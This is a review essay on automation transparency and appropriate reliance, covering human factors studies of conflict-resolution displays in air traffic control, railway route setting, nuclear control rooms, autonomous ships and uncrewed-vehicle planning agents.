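1. Draw a map of velocities for the aircraft that needs an instruction. The direction of a point from the centre is a heading, and its distance from the centre is a speed. Two circles mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly, so every possible instruction is a point in the ring between them.
2. Take another aircraft and imagine a circle with a radius of 5 miles around it. From the first aircraft, draw two lines that just touch the sides of this circle. If the other aircraft stood still, any course between the lines would lead into the circle.
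3. Because the other aircraft is moving, shift this wedge across the map by that aircraft's own velocity. Each point inside the wedge is now a combination of heading and speed that would bring the two aircraft within 5 miles of each other, if both then held their course.
4. Do the same for every other aircraft nearby and shade all the wedges. The unshaded part of the ring is the solution space.

Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots and can fly at any speed from 350 to 450 knots. Aircraft B is 40 miles north and 40 miles east of A, flying west at 400 knots. They will reach the same point in six minutes.

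A and B are 56.6 miles apart, so the edges of the wedge lie arcsin(5 ÷ 56.6), or about 5.1 degrees, on either side of its centre line. The centre line points north-east, from A towards B. After the shift, the tip of the wedge lies at B's velocity, 400 knots west, and A's present velocity falls on the centre line. The table compares four possible instructions.

| Instruction to A | Change in A's path relative to B | Closest distance | Place in the diagram |
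|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | none | 0 miles | middle of the wedge |
| Slow to 360 knots | 3.0° | 3.0 miles | inside the wedge |
| Turn right 10° | 5.0° | 4.9 miles | just inside the wedge |
| Turn right 15° | 7.5° | 7.4 miles | clear of the wedge |

Since the two aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A by one degree changes its path relative to B by only half a degree. A therefore has to turn a little more than 10 degrees left or right. To avoid B by changing speed alone, A would have to slow to less than 335 knots or exceed 478, and both speeds lie outside the ring. A controller can see this in the diagram without calculating. If the automation recommends slowing to 360 knots, the point for that speed lies in the shaded area and she should reject the advice. If it recommends turning right 15 degrees, the point lies outside the shaded area, and A will pass behind B. If a third aircraft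 made that turn unsafe, its wedge would cover the point.

She can make these checks without knowing anything about the algorithm. But the basic diagram assumes that aircraft fly straight at a constant speed, which they often would not do in free flight. It also depends on correct positions. If B's reported position were 10 miles too far east, the diagram could show A passing about 7 miles from B on its present course when the two were about to collide. An adviser using the same data would make the same error, and the diagram would seem to confirm its advice. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed in the same way.

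*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* describes a version of the interface that Borst and colleagues tested in 2017 for cases where the automation bases its advice on faulty sensor data. This version adds explicit links between the diagram and the radar display. A controller who can trace a wedge back to the aircraft that causes it can check whether that aircraft is where the automation places it. This check works only if the radar display gets its positions from a different source than the automation does.

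### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Much of the Delft research on conflict advice is about whether controllers will accept it. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) raises the concern that controllers may reject automation because they cannot see how it works.

An earlier project, MUFASA, found that controllers accepted advice more readily and performed better when it matched their own way of solving a conflict. Yet they sometimes rejected solutions they had used themselves, when they mistakenly believed that the solutions came from automation. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, starts from this puzzle. Distrust of machines would explain such rejections, but so would ordinary inconsistency, since a controller may solve the same conflict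 differently on different days. Not every rejection is a case of disuse, because a controller who replaces a sound solution with an equally good one loses little except time.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control* (Westin, Hilburn and colleagues, 2020), combines two remedies for opaque automation, as its title suggests: making the automation more transparent and fitting its advice to the individual controller. The European project MAHALO built a machine-learning system for detecting and resolving conflicts, a simulator and an experimental interface to study how such systems affect people's performance (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*).

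Matching advice to a controller's habits may make her more likely to accept it without helping her judge when to rely on it. Suppose she usually turns aircraft to the right, and the system has learned to recommend the same. When a third aircraft makes the right turn unsafe, she may overlook the danger and the system may fail to detect it, and the matching advice will reassure her. Different advice would at least give her a reason to look again.

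*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* reports a direct test of transparency with 16 participants. One group's display stated the variables that the automation used in its reasoning, while the other group's display only let people infer them. Both groups could preview a recommended solution and compare it with their own. Acceptance, workload and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups.

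With so few people, the experiment was unlikely to detect any but a very large effect. If the groups were equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about one and a half standard deviations. The preview may also have narrowed the difference between the groups, since it gave everyone a way to judge the advice. An acceptance rate alone also cannot show whether people accepted the right advice.

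### Showing the algorithm or showing the traffic

Those two displays concerned the same variables, but they reflect a wider disagreement about what a supervisor most needs to see. One approach shows the automation's reasoning, as displays for uncrewed vehicles do with graded levels of agent transparency. The other shows the constraints of the task, as the solution space diagram does, and lets the supervisor judge the advice against them.

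The argument for showing constraints is that a controller has to judge whether an instruction is safe, and she can do that without following the computation behind it. The diagram would look the same whether the advice came from a few simple rules or a large neural network. It also shows her what else she could do, while an explanation of a bad recommendation may not give her an alternative. If an adviser wrongly recommended slowing to 360 knots and gave plausible reasons, a busy controller might accept them, but the diagram would show her that the point was inside the wedge.

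The evidence from air traffic control is modest. In the 16-person experiment, people who had to infer the variables did not do detectably worse than those who saw them stated. This is consistent with the idea that showing the constraints is enough, but the experiment was too small to show that the two displays were equally good. The evidence from driving is somewhat stronger, because drivers who saw Seppelt and Lee's triangle, which showed the limits of braking, responded sooner when cruise control could not handle the situation.

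One argument for showing the reasoning is that a safe instruction isn't always a good one. In the example, turning 15 degrees either left or right avoids aircraft B. The automation may recommend the right turn because of a storm or an aircraft that has not yet entered the sector, and the basic diagram shows neither. A controller who cannot see that reason may choose the left turn and create a new problem. Process information, such as the fact that a conflict probe uses flight plans, also helps people anticipate failures.

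The best evidence for this view comes from Woroch and colleagues, who found that people made better choices under high workload when they knew how the aid worked and when to trust it. Masalonis's trained controllers also adjusted their trust to the kind of traffic. But participants in both experiments got this information in training, and neither experiment shows that continuously explaining the algorithm on screen would have had the same effect.

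The better display depends on which errors the automation is likely to make. If it sometimes calculates a bad solution from good data, a picture of the traffic will expose the error. If it calculates correctly from a false assumption, such as an outdated flight plan, the controller needs to see the assumption. If the data are wrong, neither display helps unless it includes information from an independent source. A designer could therefore draw the solution space and add the few facts it omits, such as "assumes flight plan" beside a prediction or "avoids storm" beside a recommended turn. That would take far less room than a full account of the reasoning.

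### Questions for a controller with little to do

All these displays depend on the controller paying attention. If automation handled a whole sector, she might have nothing to do for long periods. Kim's thesis cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a nearly unchanging source of information for more than about half an hour.

Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tried to keep supervisors involved by asking them questions. A panel beside the radar screen showed a yes-or-no question about every 100 seconds and allowed 30 seconds for the answer. Some questions concerned what was on the screen, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. Others required supervisors to think ahead, for example about how soon a conflict would become critical. The panel also counted right and wrong answers.

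Eight university staff and students, none of them professional controllers, answered questions while supervising a scripted system that ran the traffic. The system failed after either 7 or 29 minutes. An alarm then sounded, the questions stopped and the participants took over by hand. Each person experienced both failure times, once with easier questions and once with harder ones that involved thinking ahead.

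Workload jumped after the failures, but the jump after 29 minutes of supervision was smaller with the harder questions. The published test statistic for this result corresponds to a p-value of 0.006, not the printed 0.016, but the result is significant either way. The questions had no significant effect on how far apart people kept the aircraft, how often a collision alert was active or how many instructions people gave. No two aircraft came within 5 miles of each other in any condition.

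Every participant got one of the two kinds of question, so the experiment cannot show whether questions are better than none. It also didn't test reliance, because the alarm signalled when to take over and the automation then switched itself off. Without an alarm, a controller would have to notice a wrong recommendation herself. The questions might direct her attention to the right aircraft or distract her at the wrong moment.

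Kim and colleagues doubt that the panel would suit a working control room. It is distracting, it doesn't help people understand the automation, and it gives them no practice in controlling traffic by hand. They think it may be more useful in training, where trainees could watch the automation do the work and learn from the questions what to look for. They also suggest looking for ways to keep supervisors engaged while letting them practise manual control.

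## Rail, nuclear and ship operators: tests with professionals

Kim and colleagues asked university staff and students questions about air traffic, and Woroch and colleagues had novices reroute the aircraft. People who supervise automation for a living might respond differently to a display. They may already know what it shows, or they may get more from it because they know what to look for. Researchers have studied railway signallers at work, nuclear control room crews in a simulator, and ships' navigators interpreting traffic situations.

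### Signallers and automatic route setting

A railway signaller sets a route by fixing the points and signals so that a train can take a particular path. On parts of the British network, Automated Route Setting (ARS) does most of this work. It follows the timetable and uses algorithms to decide which train goes first when some are late. Signallers monitor it and intervene when they expect a poor decision. They rarely turn it off completely except in extreme disruption. More often they disable it over one stretch of track, or set a route before it can.

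ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict its choices from experience. Suppose a late express and a local train approach the same junction ten times in a week, and ARS would make the right choice nine times. A signaller who can't tell when the bad choice is coming has to set all ten routes herself to be sure of preventing it, and nine of those interventions are unnecessary. If a display showed the next route in time, she would have to intervene only once.

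Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, looked for a link between signallers' trust in ARS and what they did at work. A researcher sat with 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres and recorded their activity every five seconds, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. On average they spent 48% of the time purely monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper. Individuals varied a lot, even at the same workstation at the same time of day. The share of time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%.

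The signallers also used a five-point scale to rate 19 statements about ARS's reliability, competence and predictability, how well they understood it, and whether they trusted it. Overall trust was neutral. Everyone agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performed well in disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. They mostly said they understood it, though they were least sure why it made its decisions.

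Balfe and colleagues then compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more and gave higher ratings to two of the three statements about understanding, but to only one of the six about reliability and competence. Laboratory experiments had usually found that reliability and competence mattered most. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more in real safety-critical systems, where the equipment is always fairly reliable.

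The evidence for putting understanding first is weaker than that count suggests. The t statistic, which measures the gap between two groups against the spread of their answers, was 2.85 and 2.78 for the two statements about understanding and 2.43 for the statement about relying on ARS to function as it should. With 13 people, this difference is negligible. None of these results would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for making multiple comparisons, in this case 19. Reliability also had less chance to separate the groups, because everyone supervised the same system and agreed about how it performed in normal running. Laboratory experiments find large effects of reliability partly because experimenters vary it on purpose.

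### Why the correlation cannot show that a display would help

Signallers may intervene because they understand ARS poorly, but intervening may also reduce their understanding, because a signaller who sets routes before ARS can act sees fewer of its decisions. Lee and See describe the same problem for operators in manual control.

Signallers' general liking for ARS could also have raised all their ratings. That would explain why those who intervened less were more likely to agree that it gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though it doesn't show anyone its next route. Signallers may have overrated their own understanding for the same reason, and nobody tested what they knew.

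It is also unclear whether fewer interventions were better. Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse, but a signaller who prevents a bad routing decision is relying on ARS appropriately. Telling the two apart would have required comparing the delays after each intervention with the delays ARS would have caused. Signallers who spent the most time on other things were more confident that ARS was correct when they were uncertain themselves. That might be well-founded trust, or it might be complacency, which Balfe and colleagues raise as a possibility. The sessions also took place almost entirely in normal running, so they provide little evidence about disruption, when the signallers thought ARS performed badly and when understanding its limits should lead to more interventions.

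The behaviour was not very stable either. One signaller intervened far more in one session than in another at the same workstation, though both reportedly ran smoothly. Balfe and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Even if understanding does prevent needless interventions, these signallers' understanding came from training and years of practice, not from a new display. To test a display, researchers would have to add a preview of the next route at some workstations and compare interventions and delays there with those at other workstations. They would also have to make sure that signallers looked at the preview, since signallers could already query ARS from a keyboard but rarely did.

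### Nuclear crews and automation in single components

Nuclear control rooms allow that kind of comparison, because researchers can change the display in a simulator and leave the rest of the plant alone. Much of a plant's automation acts on individual components. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list five types:

- Interlocks block certain actions in safety-critical situations.
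- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep those quantities within their operating range.
- Protections do the same for values critical to safety.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Such automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, one of many problems listed in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024). Suppose a tank starts to leak five litres a second. Its controller opens the feed valve until an extra five litres a second flows in, and the level stays normal. An operator who sees only the level has no sign of the leak until the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. If she can also see that the valve is open further than usual, she can look for the leak while the valve can still open further.

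Designers sometimes hide automation on purpose. In fields such as remote-controlled robotics, engineers call a system transparent if its users can forget it is there, which is the opposite of what "automation transparency" means in a control room. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, accept that hiding fail-safe automation could free operators for other work. But they cite the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents as a warning. The aircraft's designers deliberately kept an automatic function called MCAS in the background, and it acted on faulty sensor readings.

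*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews worked in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. In the first two, the crews ran the plant themselves with automation at the component level. The new displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. Dedicated screens gave more detail about controllers and programs, and the crews got verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

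Crews with the new displays responded faster to both minor and major upsets, according to the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). The crews also detected more deviations, got further with tasks such as completing a start-up sequence, and found the work less complex. The experiments don't separate the effects of the drawings beside the components, the dedicated screens and the messages.

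Comparing the two experiments suggests that it matters whether messages include the reason for a failure. In the first, the messages identified the failed equipment, and crews rated their situation awareness no higher than with the traditional displays. In the second, awareness ratings rose when the messages also gave the reason for the failure. Because the operators rated their own awareness, the ratings may partly reflect how confident they felt.

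### A separate display for plant-wide automation

In the third experiment, the automation carried out the procedures for starting up a cold plant while the crew monitored it and dealt with interruptions. Operators using the ordinary displays had to work out its progress from plant readings. The transparent version added dedicated screens showing the current step, upcoming steps, past activity and any alerts.

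The benefits did not reappear. Crews with the extra screens were no better at reaching their goals, and their workload and situation awareness were no different. They also detected fewer deviations and checked plant information less often.

Greg Jamieson described what seems to be the same experiment in a 2011 talk, whose slides appear in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011). One screen showed the start-up procedure as a circle divided into sectors, and another listed the automation's present and planned activities. If a problem arose, the automation paused and held the plant steady until an operator pressed "Continue". Operators liked the design, and it increased their trust. They said it gave them a good overview and helped them predict what would happen. They were less sure what to do when the automation paused, and they wanted more control over it.

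Jamieson's slides also report that crews detected problems less well, but the comparison is between working with and without the plant-wide automation, so the automation itself may have caused some or all of the decline that the review links to the dedicated screens. Whatever the cause, trust and satisfaction rose while people became worse at finding problems. Similarly, the drivers in He and colleagues' study preferred the display with which they anticipated least.

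Skraaning and Jamieson think transparency may compensate for the hidden influence of automation on single components, but they warn designers not to assume that it does the same for automation that acts as an agent. Jamieson's talk suggests why the two might differ. If automation is a machine whose workings people can't see, designers should make it visible. If it is an agent working on its own, people also need to be able to direct it, and a display of its activities doesn't let them do that. The operators' wish for more control fits this explanation.

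There are other possible explanations. Jamieson and Skraaning note that operators routinely use automatic controllers and interlocks, but those in the start-up experiment were unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant. The automation also did some basic monitoring and paused when it detected a problem, so crews may have learned to wait for the pause. The experiment also varied several other factors along with transparency, including staffing and scenario complexity.

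Operators losing track of the plant seems a less likely cause. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators no longer knew what was going on and found 17 probable cases. After experts reviewed these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the decline they had expected from such a high level of automation had not occurred.

Skraaning's 2024 talk describes a new series of experiments with single operators and a simulator of a small modular reactor. In the planned scenarios, automation keeps working towards its goal after a failure it has not detected, or two automatic systems work against each other. These scenarios come closer to testing the hard part of a supervisor's job, which is recognising when to intervene, than those in which an agent stops and reports its own problem.

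### Navigators and a ship that plans its own course

Collision avoidance at sea involves a similar division of work. On a ship that navigates itself, software would choose the manoeuvres. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes how a supervisor at a remote control position might monitor the software and take over when necessary. Ships are slow to turn and change speed, so the supervisor has to judge the software's plan well before the ships are close.

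The international rules limit what counts as a good plan. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises two of them: when two ships' paths cross, the ship approaching from the other's left should manoeuvre and pass behind, and the other ship should keep its course and speed. Within those rules, a navigator still has to balance keeping a wide safety margin against keeping the delay short. An unexpected turn may be a mistake or a sensible response to a ship the supervisor has not noticed.

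Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how he and his colleagues observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information the task required, then developed the displays in workshops with five. They based the displays on four stages of the system's work: detecting conditions, analysing them, planning an action and carrying it out (van de Merwe, 2023, slide presentation). The displays show the objects the system has detected, its assessment of the risk, its planned actions and their execution.

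The detected objects, the analysis and the planned action can each expose a different error. Suppose the software plans to turn right behind a ferry, but its sensors have missed a small fishing boat on the new course. The planned turn and the reasoning about the ferry both look correct. A supervisor who has seen the boat on camera can notice that it is missing from the detected objects. If the software has detected the boat but miscalculated the risk, she needs the analysis to find the error. The Royal Majesty's map showed a position and a planned track, but it did not show that the position was only an estimate.

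Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

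More transparency, with the system's reasoning shown on the screen, improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and made navigators slower to understand what the system was doing. But transparency cancelled the effect of complex traffic on one part of situation awareness, understanding what the information meant.

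Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in time-critical applications.

The result for understanding is encouraging but partly expected, since people can more easily follow reasoning they can read. The experiment doesn't show that navigators would use the reasoning to catch mistakes. A test of that would need to include some wrong plans and have navigators decide whether to accept each plan.

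*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a test closer to ordinary bridge work. Navigators in a full-mission simulator saw a suggested route with waypoints on the electronic chart, along with symbols for approaching ships. Afterwards the researchers asked them how trustworthy and interpretable the system was and what would improve it. The answers can help designers decide what to add, but they don't measure how much navigators rely on the system.

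### Expertise, position on the screen and time pressure

All three groups were experts, but only the signallers were experienced with the automation, having used ARS for years. The nuclear operators knew their plant but not the automation that started it up, and the navigators knew collision avoidance but were interpreting an unfamiliar system. Professionals who are new to the automation may, like novices, not know when it fails, which is the knowledge that matters most for reliance. The nuclear start-up result might therefore change if crews practised with the system for months. Practice could also make parts of the display unnecessary, as an experienced signaller may not need a preview of the simpler routes.

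The nuclear results may also have differed because of where the information appeared. The successful experiments showed automatic activity beside the component, whereas operators had to look at separate screens to follow the plant-wide automation. In Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson's study, soldiers likewise did better when one graphic combined a target's identity with the aid's reliability. Operators looking at a separate screen are not looking at plant information, which could explain why crews checked it less. But the successful component displays included dedicated screens too, so separate screens are not always harmful. Experimenters could test whether position matters by keeping the plant-wide automation and drawing its current step beside the pumps and valves it is operating.

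The navigators' experiment cannot settle this, because it varied the amount and type of information rather than comparing positions. The signallers' screens showed almost nothing about what ARS would do next.

Component displays made nuclear crews faster and an account of the software's reasoning made navigators slower, but the experiments timed different tasks. The nuclear crews had to notice and respond to an upset, and the displays reduced how much they had to search through readings to work out what the automation had done. The navigators had to understand a plan, and the reasoning gave them more to take in before they were finished.

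The extra reading time matters more when supervisors have less time to act. Two ships sailing straight towards each other at 12 knots each close the distance at 24 knots. At 6 nautical miles apart they have 15 minutes, and at half a nautical mile they have 75 seconds. If the reasoning took an extra 20 seconds to read, it would use about 2% of the time in the first case and more than a quarter in the second. A designer could keep the plan on the screen and let supervisors call up the reasoning when they have minutes to spare. But the signallers made little use of their keyboard, which suggests that some supervisors would never call it up.

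## Uncrewed vehicles: how much of the planner's reasoning to show

Van de Merwe and colleagues varied how much of a ship's reasoning navigators could see. Military researchers have done the same for uncrewed vehicles, which are aircraft, boats and ground robots with nobody aboard. One person may supervise several of these while also watching camera feeds and answering headquarters. A software agent, which observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal, recommends a route or vehicle, and the supervisor accepts or rejects the recommendation. She has little time to read explanations, but without them she has to rely on the agent's past record or redo the planning herself.

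### One route at three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It follows the engineer Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, set out the three levels of information that an agent's display can offer:

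- Level 1 shows the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it plans.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it found in its surroundings.
- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

Their report opens with a scene that can illustrate all three. A squad is patrolling with a ground robot, whose display warns a soldier that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead. A rock ledge protects another path. The details that follow are invented.

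At level 1, the display reads "Destination: bridge. Leave main path, take ledge path." The soldier can check that the robot is heading for the right place but can't tell whether the detour makes sense. At level 2, the display adds "Mortar fire on main path at 06:10. Ledge gives cover." She can compare this reason with what she knows. If her commander has just radioed that friendly troops have captured the mortar, the reason no longer holds and she can stay on the main path. At level 3, the display adds "Arrival 12 minutes late, battery 30%. Ledge path passable: 70% likely." If the squad has to reach the bridge within ten minutes of the planned time, she may reject the detour even though the reason for it is sound.

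Each level can thus expose a different problem, namely a wrong goal, a false assumption or an unacceptable outcome. The model organises what a display might contain, but it doesn't predict that people will do better with all of it. It also puts the agent's reasoning and the constraints of the task together in Level 2, although designers of the earlier air traffic displays treated them as alternatives. Level 3 includes both a forecast and a probability, but a display could easily offer one without the other.

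### The squad robot

Boyce and colleagues tested displays based on the three levels with 45 college students, 15 in each group. The students watched a vehicle icon move along a fixed path and answered questions about what it was doing. Every group saw four icons for the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned green, yellow or red. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map for shelling, radio reception and terrain, with red for hazards and green for helpful conditions. The third group saw all this and a forecast of the four icons for the end of the route, and the opacity of each zone showed whether it was certain.

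On one questionnaire, trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 out of 77 in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.045) and did not appear on another trust questionnaire. The groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on four questions that everyone had the information to answer. Workload did not differ significantly either.

The students' comments may explain why the third level added so little. When the experimenters asked which parts of the display were useful, students in the second group mentioned the map zones 11 times. Those in the third group mentioned the zones only three times and the basic status icons 12 times, and none of them named the forecast or the uncertainty markings. The extra information seems to have drawn people away from the zones, or at least made the display so busy that they went back to its simplest part.

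Boyce and colleagues regard the study as a pilot because each group had 15 people. The students also couldn't accept or reject anything the robot did, so the results concern trust and understanding but not reliance.

### RoboLeader and the reason for a detour

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles: the crewed one they were riding in, an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. An agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as dense fog or heavy traffic. Over three missions it made 18 recommendations, six of which were wrong.

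Participants could catch the wrong recommendations by reading messages from their commander, which stated whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. But some messages were for other units, and participants also had to watch camera feeds for hostile targets and answer questions about the mission. Wright and colleagues measured complacency, meaning accepting advice without checking it when busy, mainly by counting how many of the six wrong recommendations each person accepted.

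Two experiments, each with 60 participants, compared three versions of RoboLeader's messages. One version gave only the recommendation, another added the reason, and the most detailed version also showed how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, for example one, four or six hours. This version is not level 3 of the SAT model, because the age of a report suggests uncertainty but does not give a forecast or a probability.

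In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the proposed detour, and the reasons were longer because they covered both routes and how RoboLeader had weighed each hazard. The percentages below are calculated from the average number of wrong decisions in each group.

| Recommendations accepted | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
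|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: correct | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| First experiment: wrong | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Second experiment: correct | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Second experiment: wrong | 17% | 15% | 25% |

In the first experiment, showing the planner's reason cut acceptance of wrong recommendations by about two-thirds and hardly changed acceptance of correct ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from 39 to 72 percentage points. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six had seen no reasons. Decisions took about 7.5 seconds with or without the reason, overall workload was similar, and people who saw the reason found as many targets on the cameras, with fewer false alarms.

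A plausible explanation is that seeing the agent's reason helped people know which of the commander's messages to recall. If they can see that the agent is avoiding fog, they only need to remember that the fog has lifted. Without that reason, they have to work out why the agent's plan is to "change route" and then whether the reason still applies.

Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues think it created ambiguity. A supervisor can't tell from the age alone whether a four-hour-old report still holds, because fog may clear in an hour while a roadblock may stay all day. The message was only slightly longer, so reading time cannot explain the difference. People who saw the age reported less frustration than those who saw only the reason (34 against 49 out of 100), perhaps because they felt better informed, but this difference was not statistically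 significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The ratings would again have misled a designer. People who saw the reason without its age caught the most mistakes, but they rated RoboLeader significantly less usable than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it the least, though the difference was significant only when compared with the people who saw the age. Their low trust was reasonable, because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

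### What a fuller map did to good advice

In the second experiment, neither the reason nor its age significantly changed how many wrong recommendations people accepted. One explanation is that there was less room to improve, since people who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong recommendation in six, compared with more than half in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues conclude that information about the surroundings profoundly affected how well people used the agent, and that more of it may reduce some of the harm from badly chosen explanations.

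With the fuller map, people also rejected about 30% of RoboLeader's correct recommendations, compared with about 7% in the first experiment. The measure of complacency does not include these rejections. People who were shown the reason made fewer correct decisions overall, 13.3 out of 18 instead of 15.7. Those who were not shown it also did slightly worse, at 13.2 instead of 14.1. The extra hazard icons seem to have made people doubt the agent in general. They replaced misuse with disuse, and decisions took longer, at about 11 to 12.5 seconds.

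This comparison is less reliable than those within each experiment, because the participants were different people and those given reasons had longer messages to read. Still, of all six groups, the one given a short reason on the simpler map did best. In the second experiment, participants' answers to a questionnaire about how readily they depend on automation accounted for about 14% of the variation in their route scores, while the version of RoboLeader's message made no significant difference to those scores.

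More information did not always help in these studies. Showing the squad robot's forecasts did not increase trust, showing the age of a report made people worse at catching mistakes, and showing a fuller map led them to reject good detours. Each addition was relevant to the decision, but people had to work out for themselves how to use it.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have studied the same question with a simpler task, in which each person makes many more decisions. A participant chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Each vehicle has a travel time, a fuel requirement and a score for how easily others could discover it, and lower is better for all three. Percentages on the screen show how much weight each one carries. Symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's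 figures if they lie on its path. An aid called the Recommender calculates the results and proposes one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B.

Suppose travel time counts for 80%. The map lists 30 minutes for an aircraft and 36 for a ground robot. Rain on the aircraft's path adds 12 minutes, bringing its time to 42, so the robot is the better choice. If the Recommender doesn't account for the rain, it will propose the aircraft.

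Three displays would make this mistake visible to different degrees. A *weights-only* display shows how much each quantity counts but not the vehicles' scores. A *final-scores* display adds bars of 30 and 36 minutes and labels the aircraft "better" on time. Someone who has done the sum herself will see that 30 is wrong, but not why. A *full-working* display also puts a symbol above the bar for each condition the aid took into account, with the minutes that condition added or subtracted. Here, the aircraft's bar would have no rain symbol above it, although there is one on the aircraft's path.

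### When the aid is less reliable

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared the final-scores display with the full-working one. The 193 participants, students and members of the public, each made 120 choices with one display. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of them and 65% of the time for the other half. Without giving figures, the experimenters told the first half that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and the second half that it was only reasonably reliable. Everyone had up to a minute per mission and learned afterwards whether they and the aid had been right.

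People with the full-working display handled 94% of the correct recommendations properly, compared with 88% for people with the final-scores display. The full-working group also made correct decisions faster (13.5 seconds instead of 18) and rated their workload slightly lower (53 out of 100 instead of 58). The extra detail apparently saved them some arithmetic.

The benefit depended on how reliable the aid was. With the final-scores display, people handled correct recommendations from the less reliable aid less well, but with the full working, reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that an unreliable aid usually causes. People could judge each recommendation on its merits rather than by the aid's general record, which is the kind of temporal specificity that Lee and See wanted.

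But the scoring makes it hard to tell how much of this was disuse. Participants also had to state whether the aid's information was accurate, and when its recommendation was correct, they were scored as successful only if they got both answers right. Sometimes the aid made an error that did not change which vehicle was better. A person who chose the right vehicle but missed the error scored the same as one who rejected good advice. The less reliable aid made more errors, so it probably gave people more chances to miss a harmless one, and showing the full working made such errors easier to see. An earlier experiment with a swarm of vehicles, which Gegoff and colleagues cite, found that transparency improved the use of automation but this benefit did not depend on reliability.

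The full working did not help people reject wrong recommendations. When the aid was highly reliable, people accepted 35% of its wrong recommendations with the full working and 33% with the final scores. With the full working, acceptance of wrong recommendations was 11 percentage points higher for the highly reliable aid than for the less reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues think people saw less need to check an aid that was usually right, but the study did not track where people looked, so they may instead have read the working and failed to understand it.

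People can misuse a reliable aid at a higher rate than a less reliable one and still make fewer mistakes in total. Over 120 missions, the reliable aid gave inaccurate information 12 times and the less reliable one 42 times. Even if every inaccuracy had led to a wrong recommendation, people shown the full working would have accepted about four wrong recommendations from the reliable aid and about ten from the other. Checking a reliable aid less often may be a sensible use of time, unless one accepted error could be disastrous.

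### Reasons against a statement of confidence

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked whether people also benefit from knowing how confident the aid is. Their 131 students had 25 seconds for each choice, and the aid was right 75% of the time. Each student did 100 missions with the weights-only display and 100 with the full-working display. For 67 of them, the aid also labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters told these students that the aid was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% when "somewhat" confident, and these rates were exact. The other 64 students saw no confidence labels.

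| | Weights only | Full working | Weights and confidence | Full working and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% | 28% | 27% |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
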